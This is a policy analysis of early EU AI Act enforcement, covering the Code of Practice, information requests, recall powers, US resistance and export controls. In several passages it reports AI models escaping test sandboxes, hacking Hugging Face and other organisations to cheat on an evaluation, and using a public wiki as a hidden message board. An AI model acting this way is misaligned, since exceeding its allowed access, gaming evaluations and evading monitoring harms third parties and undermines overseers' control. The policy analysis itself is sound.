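The disputes also spanned different American presidencies. The Obama administration opposed the airline charge with a law it never used, while Trump ended talks with Canada in a social media post. The DMA and the Australian age limit are still under pressure, so their rows could change within a year. If the Commission cancelled the Google fine after a tariff threat, the case for European leverage would be much weaker.

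## The first months of AI Act enforcement against frontier developers

The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not penalise violations until its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. About two weeks earlier, OpenAI had confirmed that two of its models had broken into another company's systems. By early December, the AI Office had sent questions to more than 30 developers. The Commission had warned that it could recall a model but had announced no fine or order against a developer.

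### Who signed the Code of Practice

The Code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only developers of the most capable models are subject to the safety chapter, which sets out the four risks they must assess. When the Commission published its first list of signatories in August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral had signed the whole Code. No large Chinese developer was on the list.

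Meta refused to sign any of the Code of Practice. Joel Kaplan, its global affairs chief, wrote that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, complaining that other parts would harm innovation and that the copyright rules went too far. Google signed the whole Code but warned that the rules could slow AI development in Europe and expose trade secrets.

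These complaints are about cost and legal overreach, not censorship. xAI's choice is the most interesting because Musk has attacked European platform rules as censorship. xAI accepted the chapter on weapons, hacking and loss of control, even though it also covers manipulation, and rejected the copyright chapter, which could limit what a developer trains on.

Signing the Code added little burden for the companies, since the legal duties apply whether or not they sign. The Commission warned in its guidelines that companies outside the Code could expect more requests for information, so signing was partly a way to avoid paperwork.

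Another voluntary code has many more signatories, and the two are easy to confuse. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that more than 180 organisations signed a code on transparency. That code covers the labelling of AI-generated content and does not address catastrophic risk.

### What the 2026 amendment postponed

The July 2026 amendment delayed the AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants. It did not change the timetable for general-purpose models.

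| Rules | Original date | Date after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems sold on their own | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Duties on general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2026 | Unchanged |

It also added the ban on "nudification" tools.

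If the US government was behind the amendment, it got a poor deal. The duties that stayed on schedule fall mainly on American developers, while the postponed ones fall on anyone who sells or uses AI in hiring, lending, medicine or machinery, including many European companies.

The delay has good European explanations. National authorities weren't ready. Each member state was supposed to name a contact point for market supervision by August 2025, but only eight had done so by March 2026, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, had also asked for a two-year pause on both the high-risk rules and the duties on models. They got a shorter delay, which covered only the high-risk rules.

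American companies also sell high-risk systems, so they gained from the delay too. Pressure can also work without changing a law's text. A New York Times investigation from September, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), found that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and her colleagues had not decided whether to regulate AI further and were worried about the economic and geopolitical consequences of acting alone. As with digital taxes, Washington may have more influence over the EU's next AI law than over the AI Act.

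### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 two OpenAI models, including its flagship, Sol, broke out of a secure test environment. They used an unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then hacked into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, they did this to cheat on the evaluation they were taking. Stan calls it the first documented case of its kind.

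Similar admissions followed. Anthropic disclosed that a model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In September Google said a Gemini model had entered three real companies' systems during a security test. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the model had guessed passwords it took to be part of the exercise.

The facts are easier to establish after such an accident than in a case about speech. X's lawyers still deny that the blue checkmark misled anyone, and people are unlikely to agree on how much a recommender system harms public debate. OpenAI confirmed that its models broke into Hugging Face, so nobody disputes the breach. Hugging Face also has its headquarters in New York, so an American official who called European questions about the breach a pretext would have to explain why an attack on an American company didn't deserve any.

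After the Hugging Face breach, members of the European Parliament pressed the Commission for more enforcement, whereas with the DSA the loudest demands had come from Washington and were for less. Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company blog post. Axel Voss, a German conservative and an ally of von der Leyen, said enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted. In the model of retaliation described earlier, this pressure makes inaction more politically damaging for the Commission, so it should take a larger threat to stop it from enforcing the Act.

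Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay arguing for a pause so that safety research could catch up, and OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Musk backed the idea. None of these company leaders was asking for EU fines, but their warnings make it harder for a government to argue that Europe invented the danger to hurt their companies.

Accidents don't persuade everyone. In September, two months after the breach, President Trump dismissed fears of AI destroying humanity as a "hoax". Public alarm may also fade if the next year passes quietly, and a regulator that relies on it would then have no more support than it had before the breach.

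### Does the Act cover a model that is still being tested?

OpenAI may have a legal defence because the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, argues that a developer could therefore avoid the safety duties for a model it never intended to release.

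The Commission disagrees, and told Soares that the duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told her that legal experts have no clear consensus. He pointed out that the Act is a product law, and that many of its concepts assume somebody has put a product on sale.

Suppose a developer starts training a model in January, tests it from March and plans to sell it from July. In April the model escapes and damages another company's servers. Under the Commission's reading, the developer's duties began in January. Under the narrow reading, they would begin only in July, and if the accident persuaded the developer to cancel the launch, they would never begin, so developers would avoid these duties for the models they think too dangerous to sell.

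The defence may be weaker than it looks in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI would struggle to call Sol a prototype if some version of it was already on sale in Europe.

This argument is probably more useful than the charge of censorship to a home government that wants to protect its developers. A test in California of a model that Europeans cannot buy looks like an American matter, much as the part of a flight outside Europe did in the dispute over airline emissions. The Commission can answer the argument more easily when the damage occurs in Europe, as it did in a later incident in Austria.

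American law has a similar but smaller gap. Huxiu notes that Illinois's safety law explicitly covers model development and that California's counts the compute used in retraining. But the main disclosure duties in both laws depend on deployment.

### Who received the first requests

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 August | AI Office sends its first formal requests for information |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its report on the Hugging Face breach |
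| 31 August | Commission designates ChatGPT under the DSA |
| 7 September | Commission confirms that OpenAI has filed an incident report |
| 10 September | EU cybersecurity agency is testing two frontier models |
| 11 September | Commission says it could recall models |
| 14 October | Euronews reports an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic |
| November | Commission asks both companies for more details |

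Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the first request was headed "Simple request for information", though he thinks it was less simple than that. He describes supervision before August as "very cooperative" and says the AI Office had since come to expect companies to have their documents ready. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

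The requests went to more than 30 developers. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, said some questions were about safety and security and others about copyright and transparency. On safety, the AI Office asked how developers protect their models from security threats, whether they let outsiders test them, and how they monitor the models after release.

Reports differ on whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among the first companies to receive formal requests. Huxiu listed both in early September, along with Google, but noted that the Commission had not published the full list. Ten days later, Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, wrote that the Commission had not said whether the two had received a formal request. He cited a report by Agence Europe that the questions had gone mainly to companies with no informal contact with the AI Office, and both developers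 were already talking to the office.

In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies over agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and then sent the companies requests. EU technology chief Henna Virkkunen did not name the companies, but said that the first requests had gone to developers of the most advanced models around the world.

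In November the Commission asked both companies for more information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a report by the news site Rapporteur in which a Commission spokesperson described the questions. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

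OpenAI and Anthropic had almost certainly received requests from the AI Office by mid-October, but they may not have been in the first batch of 24 August. The timing matters for judging how bold the regulator was. If it at first wrote mainly to companies it didn't know and relied on voluntary cooperation from the two at the centre of the scandal, it started cautiously. That could also have been efficient, since there is little point in formally demanding documents that a company is already sending. Either way, the Office went beyond voluntary cooperation when the documents fell short.

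### One incident report, and one missing

The incident report that the Commission confirmed on 7 September concerned DseWiki, a wiki in Graz, Austria, and not Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents had been using the wiki as a message board, which OpenAI publicly acknowledged on 5 September.

Regnier would not say when the report had arrived. Cornelißen rightly treats that as important, because such reports are due without undue delay and The Next Web had reported that OpenAI's leaders knew about the wiki weeks before the company's public statement. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI told the AI Office promptly and only the public late, or told both late. A regulator can easily check whether a company met a reporting deadline, but the deadline puts public pressure on the regulator only if somebody publishes the dates.

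Regnier also said that incident reports are "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about the measures a company plans to take. Deciding whether a report is precise enough takes judgement, as it did with X's advertising archive.

In the other, simpler case, OpenAI's models escaped from testing in May and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of code for the programming language Ruby. Outside researchers published their account of the attack on 11 September. According to Soares, the Commission has since acknowledged that OpenAI never filed the report that the AI Act required.

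If that is right, this is the closest a frontier developer has come so far to a clear-cut breach, although OpenAI could argue that the Act didn't cover a model in testing or that the incident wasn't serious. The Commission also has a good reason to be cautious, because the incident happened three months before its enforcement powers began. But it can't justify a delay by saying it is still studying the company's safeguards, as it could if the duty were vaguer.

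The RubyGems case also shows how much self-assessment depends on developers disclosing problems. According to Huxiu, safety experts found that OpenAI's staff had noticed unusual communications during testing in May and let the training continue. OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face breach, published more than a month after it happened, described several kinds of misbehaviour by models running with reduced safeguards. The AI Office has since opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on others' models, through which it could receive evidence that a developer would rather not disclose.

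### Testing, and the threat of a recall

By 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. This is probably the most encouraging fact of the period for a host regulator. Two American developers let a European agency examine some of their most capable models within weeks of the enforcement powers taking effect, and the US government did not stop them, whereas China long refused to allow audit inspections.

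Testing by ENISA differs from a formal evaluation by the AI Office, though, and a company may welcome experts looking for weaknesses when the results can't easily lead to a penalty. Cooperation would mean more if it continued after a bad result.

The next day Regnier took a harder tone. "It is high time for these providers to get their house in order," he told reporters, adding that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases. Cornelißen notes that the Commission had never before publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents. He thinks a recall is unlikely but advises companies to plan for one.

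The threat of a recall is weaker than it sounds. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a developer can say it has fixed the problem or has replaced the model with another. Developers replace their leading models within months, so a recall has to come quickly to do them much harm. It would also hurt the European businesses that had built products on the model. A regulator might be more willing to limit one feature, such as a model's access to the internet, until the developer fixed the fault, and Pandit suggested something similar.

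### Thirty-six people

Stan reported that the AI Office unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect. The New York Times later reported about 40 in the AI safety unit. Requests have gone out to more than 30 developers, so there is roughly one staff member per company, and the same staff have to follow the research, examine models and read incident reports. The AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing.

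The AI Office's shortage of engineers makes it harder to assess a developer's answers, which may run to thousands of pages, and the developer's own safety teams know far more about the model. The shortage also makes the enforcement record harder to interpret. If a case takes two years, an observer won't know whether officials were afraid of the US government or had too few engineers. A government that wanted to be lenient with American companies without saying so could keep the office small.

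In November, several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote to EU leaders. They argued that the heaviest duties depend on developers' own declarations, and that the EU needs the capacity to check claims about compute and test results. They also asked the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. Uuk summarises the letter in a newsletter published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict AI rules. Budgets may be a better sign of the EU's intentions than speeches, because Virkkunen can promise enforcement without funding it.

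### ChatGPT under two laws

Google and Meta had duties under both the DSA and the AI Act before OpenAI did, and Grok is part of X, which is also subject to the DSA. Most of these companies' DSA duties come from older products, such as search engines and social networks, whereas OpenAI's ChatGPT is a single product that now raises questions under both laws.

| Question about ChatGPT | Law | Type of duty |
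|---|---|---|
| Do its answers distort an election debate? | DSA | Discretionary, content-linked |
| Do its choices of source push some news outlets out of sight? | DSA | Discretionary, content-linked |
| Can the public search an archive of its advertisements? | DSA | Mixed, technical |
| Could its model help someone attack a power grid? | AI Act | Discretionary, technical |
| Did OpenAI report a serious incident on time? | AI Act | Closer to bright-line, technical |

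The archive matters because OpenAI had announced weeks earlier that it would open ChatGPT to advertisers across Europe. Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that researchers will also gain a right to request data to study systemic risks. Both duties resemble ones that X broke, so OpenAI knows roughly what the Commission expects.

The political danger is that from January 2027 the Commission will review ChatGPT's effects on elections and civic discourse while also enforcing AI safety rules against OpenAI. A similar combination let critics call the X fine a pretext. Until August, they had little basis for saying the same about an AI safety case against OpenAI. If the Commission fined OpenAI for failing to contain an agent after the reviews began, a congressional committee could claim that it was really punishing the company for ChatGPT's answers about immigration.

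The AI Act's maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover, half the maximum under the Digital Services Act (DSA). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €1.2 billion under the DSA for mishandling risks to public debate, but only €600 million under the AI Act for failing to reduce the risk that its model helps someone build a weapon.

Lena-Maria Böswald, of the think tank interface, sees the DSA as the main law for risks from how people use ChatGPT, and the AI Act as necessary to cover how OpenAI builds its models. To handle the overlap, she recommends that the two enforcement teams connect their assessments and share a common matrix of risks, according to Uuk. That would avoid duplicate work and gaps, but it would also make it harder to argue that a cybersecurity case has nothing to do with speech. The teams could share evidence and still keep their cases, decisions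 and public statements separate, which the Commission did not do with X.

The designation may also bring ChatGPT under a third set of rules. Vermeulen and Lemoine think it is no longer far-fetched that the Digital Markets Act, which covers search engines, could apply if ChatGPT meets the thresholds. The US government has already opened a trade investigation in response to that law.

Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, has no service designated under the DSA. If American officials describe AI Act enforcement against OpenAI as censorship but react mildly to a similar case against Anthropic, OpenAI's DSA designation is probably part of the reason.

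### Washington's reaction so far

American officials have not attacked the requests, the recall warning or ChatGPT's designation the way they attacked the X fine. Their reported opposition is to international AI rules more broadly. Virkkunen has acknowledged that Washington resists such rules because it thinks they would hold back innovation, but has said that the EU will keep pursuing an agreement and enforcing its own law. Finland and Norway have launched an initiative for an international body to monitor AI safety. Twenty other countries have signed it, and the EU supports it.

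That objection is about cost rather than censorship, as one would expect when the duties are mostly technical. But the EU has not yet done much that an American official would need to oppose, since a few lawyers can answer a letter in some weeks. A fine of several hundred million euros, or an order keeping a new model out of Europe, would be a much better test of how American officials respond.

Republicans in Congress haven't attacked the AI Office's questions about test environments and security the way they attacked the DSA. The lack of fines under the AI Act doesn't fully explain this, because they were calling the DSA censorship months before the first fine under it. This is modest evidence that a rule on a technical subject provokes less opposition, at least in its early stages.

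After the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, European officials renewed their push for a global agreement on AI, hoping that a weaker president and public anger at technology companies would help, the Financial Times reported. Von der Leyen said that working with Congress offered an opportunity but would take time. If the Commission fined OpenAI next year, a friendlier Congress would not protect it from the White House.

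### How long a case would take

Even a determined regulator would probably not have fined anyone by now. The fastest risk-related fine under the DSA, against Temu, came 19 months after the Commission opened the case. If the AI Office had opened a case on the day it sent its first requests and worked at that pace, it would fine a developer in March 2028. At the pace of the X case, the fine would come in August 2028, and at the pace of the AliExpress case, in December 2028, shortly before Trump's term ends in January 2029. The slower cases against Meta took up to 31 months just to reach preliminary findings, and at that pace a decision would come during the next president's term.

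Four months is also too short a time to judge compliance. OpenAI may well have tightened its test environments since July, but it had other reasons to do so, including embarrassment, worried customers and the risk of being sued. Better evidence of the Act's effect would be an expensive safeguard against a danger that hasn't yet caused a scandal, such as models helping people make biological weapons, especially if a developer adopted it after the AI Office had found the developer's first answers inadequate.

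The Commission should not need 19 months to resolve the case of the missing RubyGems report. It has to decide whether the reporting duty covered a model in testing, whether the incident was serious, and whether it can penalise something that happened before August. These are real legal questions, but answering them doesn't require laboratory work or years of data, so a shortage of engineers would be a weak reason for the case to still be open at the end of 2027.

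## Legal powers over a developer based in the United States

The European Commission doesn't need the US government's permission to fine an American developer or tell it to withdraw a model. But the developer's staff, computers and records are mostly in the United States, where European officials have no authority. Most steps in enforcing the AI Act therefore depend on the developer's cooperation, and the US government could make some kinds of cooperation illegal.

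| Step | What the Commission needs from the developer | What Washington could do |
|---|---|---|
| Representative in the EU (Article 54) | An appointment before the model goes on sale | Very little |
| Documents (Article 91) | Full and honest answers | Forbid the release of sensitive documents |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Access beyond what ordinary customers get | Require an export licence for that access |
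| Mitigation, restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | A change to the model, or an end to EU sales | Retaliate |
| Fines (Article 101) | Payment, or assets in the EU | Retaliate, while US courts decline to collect |

### Documents and tests

A developer based outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before putting a general-purpose model on the market there, which gives the Commission a European address for its letters. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, e-mails many of its notices directly to American companies. Byrne, a lawyer who has fought several of these notices and campaigns against them, argues in *America Strikes Back Against Foreign Censors With The Rulli GRANITE Act* (2026) that American law doesn't recognise service by e-mail. Appointing a representative avoids that dispute, but the representative can't hand over documents that the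 developer refuses to send.

Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, officials may request the documents that the Act requires developers to keep, and anything else they need to check compliance. Each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the possible fines. A developer's lawyers may answer for it, but the developer remains responsible if the answer is incomplete or misleading. Refusing a request is itself punishable, as Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models*. The Commission can therefore fine an unresponsive developer without proving that its model was unsafe.

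A misleading answer is harder to punish, because officials first have to discover what the developer left out. Articles 91 to 93 give them no power to search the developer's offices, and they could not use such a power in San Francisco anyway, so they have to rely on whistleblowers, customers, outside researchers and their own tests.

Under Article 92, the Commission can test a model or have others test it. Cornelißen notes that it can also fine a developer for refusing access. For a model already on sale, officials could open an account, much as the Commission had someone buy chargers from Temu. Testing through an account would show how the public version behaves with its safeguards on. Testers need a version without safeguards to learn what the model could do if they failed, and only the developer can supply that version.

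### Orders to change or withdraw a model

The wording of the European Commission's *Article 93* is milder than its effect. The Commission "may request" measures, but it can fine a developer that ignores the request. It may request three kinds of measure:

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the representative;
- measures to reduce a risk, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level;
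- restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model.

The duties that the Commission can order a developer to obey under Article 93 don't include the safety duties in Article 55. The Commission can fine a developer for protecting its model badly against theft. But to demand better protection under Article 93, it would apparently have to evaluate the model first and find a serious risk.

Article 93 doesn't require an evaluation before a recall, even though a recall is the harshest measure. It requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably still expect strong evidence, and a recital reproduced by Springlex (2024) gives developers procedural rights from EU product law, including a chance to be heard. A developer that wanted to delay an order could use this uneven drafting to dispute which power the Commission should have used.

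Settling is easier than issuing an order. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before requesting anything, and the Commission can make the developer's commitments on systemic risk binding. These commitments can also cover details that the Commission would struggle to justify in an order, such as how many engineers must watch a test.

Withdrawing a model is simple if it runs on the developer's own servers, because the developer can block European customers. It is much harder if the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works. Anyone may then have a copy, and ordering the developer to withdraw the model won't retrieve those copies.

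### Why American courts won't collect the fine

The maximum fine under Article 101 is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fixed amount applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million.

If a developer refused to pay a fine and had no assets in Europe, the Commission would have to ask an American court to collect it. The court would almost certainly refuse. Under the *revenue rule*, American courts don't collect other governments' taxes, and they treat foreign penalties much the same way. Byrne (2026), in *Rep. Warren Davidson Introduces the HOMEFRONT Act*, cites tax cases from 1806 and 1929 to show how old the rule is. In the 1929 case, Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a court should not judge another state's public policies, because doing so affects relations between governments.

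The rule applies whatever the fine is for. An American court would be as unwilling to collect a fine for a late incident report as one for failing to remove a post, so clear or technical drafting does not make the Commission's fines easier to collect there. American courts do often enforce foreign awards of damages to private parties. A European hospital that won compensation from a developer might therefore be able to collect it in California.

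Within the EU, national authorities can enforce the Commission's fines without an American court's involvement, much as they would enforce a court judgment. They can seize the developer's bank balances and property, or money that European customers owe it. As in the X case, there may be a dispute over which companies in a group have to pay.

Fines are hard to enforce against a company with no assets to seize, as the case of the American message board 4chan shows. Ofcom fined 4chan £20,000 after it refused to provide a risk assessment, and later another £520,000. According to Byrne, who represents 4chan, it operates only in the United States. 4chan refused to pay and sued Ofcom in Washington. Byrne estimates that Ofcom's staff spent about 2,800 hours on the case and got no compliance.

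Frontier developers can't easily copy 4chan, because they want European businesses as customers. Many smaller companies also seem to comply even when nobody could force them to. Ofcom confirmed sending 197 information notices to businesses with US addresses, and the office of Ohio Republican Rep. Warren Davidson (2026) states that almost all recipients quietly complied. This may overstate compliance. Byrne counts four public refusals and treats the other 193 notices as apparently obeyed, but some companies may have ignored theirs.

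### American proposals to block foreign regulators

Since early 2026, legislators in several states and in Congress have proposed laws against what they call foreign censorship. The usual model, which supporters call a GRANITE Act, stops American courts from enforcing certain foreign orders. Some versions also let the target of an order sue the foreign regulator.

| Proposal | Status | Right to sue a foreign regulator |
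|---|---|---|
| Wyoming GRANITE Act, 2026 | Passed the state House 46–12 in February; the full Senate never considered it | Yes, with damages |
| Wyoming draft for 2027 | Committee draft, not yet approved for introduction | No |
| New Hampshire GRANITE Act | Filed in September for the 2027 session | No |
| Federal GRANITE Act (H.R. 10174) | Introduced in August, then sent to the House Judiciary Committee | Yes, for a declaration only |
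| HOMEFRONT Act | Introduced in the House in September | Yes, with $25,000 in damages |

None of these proposals is law. West Virginia's version died in committee, and both federal bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before the new Congress meets in January 2027. The Wyoming Legislature's *Wyoming GRANITE Act* (2026) lists the votes on the first Wyoming bill, and Byrne's *U.S. Web Censorship Shield Law Tracker* (2026) covers most of the other proposals.

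Whether these bills would cover AI safety duties depends on their wording. To fall under H.R. 10174, a foreign law must restrict expression as its main purpose or substantial effect, target expression by its content, viewpoint or speaker, or force disclosures that would discourage expression. The law must also be one that would conflict with the First Amendment if an American court recognised it. Byrne thinks "expression" includes developing AI models, and lists the AI Act among the foreign laws that the bill is meant to counter.

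Based on the compelled-speech cases, this definition probably wouldn't cover duties to secure models or file factual incident reports, but it might cover a duty to judge whether a danger is acceptable or to limit political persuasion.

The bill's definition covers "any law" that meets the test and doesn't clearly separate the duties within that law. A developer could argue that the manipulation duty makes the whole AI Act a censorship law, and use the bill against a fine for poor cybersecurity. The 2027 draft in the Wyoming Legislature's *Protected expression-limits on foreign judgments* (2026) is narrower. It applies only where protected expression is a "substantial factor" in the conduct behind the penalty, and a court could enforce the rest of a foreign order separately. The draft also clearly covers supranational bodies like the Commission.

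The HOMEFRONT Act may not cover the Commission's orders and fines, because it applies to those "issued by a foreign court" and the Commission is not a court. Byrne noticed this gap and proposed adding foreign states, so Congress could close it with a short amendment.

Congress could also drop the speech test. R Street's *How the GRANITE Act Fights Foreign Censorship of Americans* cites as a precedent the SPEECH Act of 2010, which passed unanimously and blocks foreign libel judgments that fail First Amendment standards. A more useful precedent for AI is a bill that the Senate passed unanimously in April 2026, described in Transnational Litigation Blog's *The Protecting Americans from Russian Litigation Act*. The bill would stop American courts from enforcing certain foreign judgments over contracts that US sanctions had disrupted. Congress could name foreign AI rules in a similar law without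 mentioning censorship.

A broader shield would do little to change whether fines are collected, because American courts already refuse to enforce foreign fines. Allowing lawsuits against regulators could matter more. Wyoming's first bill set minimum damages at $1 million or the maximum threatened fine, whichever was greater, so a threat to fine a developer €900 million could have led to a claim of that size against the Commission. But a state can't remove the immunity that federal law gives foreign governments, which is one reason R Street thinks Congress should handle the matter.

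The HOMEFRONT Act would forbid American officials to help a foreign government investigate speech that the First Amendment protects. A US agency with worrying test results on a model might then hesitate to share them with the AI Office, even if they concerned only hacking. Wyoming's own legislative staff warned that individual employees may struggle to tell which foreign requests involve protected expression.

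### When would a developer leave?

If a developer dislikes the rules enough, it can stop selling in the EU. Take an invented developer with a worldwide turnover of €30 billion. Its maximum fine under the AI Act is €900 million. If a fifth of its sales are in the EU and it makes a 10% margin on them, its yearly EU profit is

€30 billion × 0.2 × 0.1 = €600 million

The maximum fine therefore equals 18 months of EU profit. That is a heavy loss, but a developer that expects to stay in business for many years should pay it and keep operating in the EU. Leaving wouldn't cancel the fine, and the Commission could still seize any assets the developer left there.

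Repeated fines are a different matter. Let s be the EU's share of sales, m the profit margin there and p the yearly chance of a maximum fine. On average, the developer loses money by staying if

0.03 × p > s × m

Worldwide turnover appears on both sides and cancels out, so the result doesn't depend on a developer's size once its turnover exceeds €500 million. In the example, s × m is 0.02, and the developer should leave if it expects a maximum fine in more than two years out of three. No regulator has fined a company nearly that often.

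The cost of safeguards can make leaving the EU market more attractive. Suppose the developer must add a safeguard that costs 1.5% of sales, and still sees a one-in-four chance each year that the Commission will find the safeguard inadequate and impose the maximum fine. The expected fine is €225 million a year. Using the safeguard worldwide costs another €450 million, and the total of €675 million exceeds the developer's EU profit. If it can sell a separate European version, the safeguard costs only €90 million and it should stay. A threat to leave is therefore more believable when a rule forces a developer to change its product worldwide.

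But the 10% margin probably understates the cost of leaving. The developer's €5.4 billion in EU costs includes a share of the cost of training models, which it would have to pay anyway. If that share is €2.4 billion, leaving saves only €3 billion a year in costs and loses €6 billion in sales, so the developer is €3 billion a year worse off. Even a maximum fine every year wouldn't justify leaving.

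Scarce computing power, however, can make leaving Europe less costly. A developer without enough chips to meet demand could use its European capacity to serve customers elsewhere. If it replaced five-sixths of the lost business on the same terms, leaving would cost it about €500 million a year instead of €3 billion. A regulator judging whether a threat to leave is real should therefore find out whether the developer has unmet demand, as well as how much it earns in Europe.

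Competition weakens a developer's threat to leave Europe. If only one developer leaves, its rivals get its customers, and some of those customers won't come back. The threat is stronger if all the leading developers dislike the same rule. A developer could also keep offering its older models in Europe and hold back only the newest one. It would lose much less revenue that way, and its European customers would still complain to their governments.

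If a developer leaves the European market, the regulator loses future fines, some of its grounds for demanding documents, and the ability to threaten restrictions on sales. Withdrawal also hurts European customers. When an American order cut off two Anthropic models in June 2026, the European game developers' federation EGDF complained that studios had to replace tools for prototyping, translation and testing overnight.

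Withdrawing a model from the European market may also leave the danger in place. Withdrawal protects European patients from a model that gives bad medical advice, but if a model can help someone break into a power company, an attacker in another country can still use it against a European one. Withdrawal is therefore a poor remedy for most of the risks that the Code's safety chapter covers, except as a way to make the developer fix the problem.

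### Models that never go on sale

Some of the most capable models may never reach customers. A developer could use one internally for a year to write code and design the next model. If thieves copied the model or it escaped onto the internet, it could harm people in Europe even though it had never been sold there.

The EU's market powers don't work well against a model that nobody has supplied, because the Commission can't usefully withdraw it. Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* gives the AI Act's definition of making a model available on the market, which is supplying it for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of business. The Commission's view that the duties last for a model's whole life would let it fine the developer for mishandling the model, but only if the courts accept that the duties covered the model at all.

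The Commission still has some practical leverage if the developer sells other models in the EU. It can ask how the developer built those models, whether it used an unreleased model to build them, and who had access to that unreleased model. A developer that sells nothing in the EU has little reason to answer.

The home state can regulate these models directly because the computers and staff are on its territory. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to send state officials summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally. A European regulator could learn a good deal if California shared this information, which is another reason limits on official cooperation matter.

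### American control over foreign access

The US government's own powers go much further. On 12 June 2026, it ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check every user's nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

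The government was worried that a way around Fable 5's safeguards might help people find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic obeyed, though it replied that the flaws it had seen were minor and that other public models could find them too. On 26 June the Commerce Department let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and it lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored access the next day, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

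The legal basis for the order was doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's note, explains that the department treated remote use of a model as an export. The department had taken the opposite view of remote access to software in published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests legislators thought it lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) called the breadth of the order unprecedented and noted that the government had not published the order or its reasons for it.

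The order, doubtful or not, took effect at once, whereas an EU recall would probably come after a dialogue, an evaluation and a hearing. Anthropic also had far more to lose by defying its home government than by defying the EU. The company said that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

The US government put milder pressure of the same kind on OpenAI, asking it to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). GovConWire reported that Anthropic, after its own negotiations, made four commitments to the government, including one to let officials evaluate models before release.

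European officials objected mainly to the discrimination. A Commission spokesperson said that such measures should not discriminate against partners (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) described the order as a step towards making it normal for governments to cut off foreign services. The US government has often accused the EU of discriminating by nationality, but its own order excluded every foreigner from a commercial product. The order also restricted the models because they might help hackers, which makes it harder for American officials to call a European limit on the same ability censorship.

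If the Commission fined an American developer, the US government could threaten to use export controls to cut European customers off from that developer's best models. Unlike a developer that chooses to leave, the government wouldn't lose sales by doing this. The developer still would, so it would have good reason to lobby against the threat. The June order shows that the US government can cut off access, but it was issued for security reasons unrelated to the AI Act, so it doesn't show that the government would do so to protect a company from a fine.

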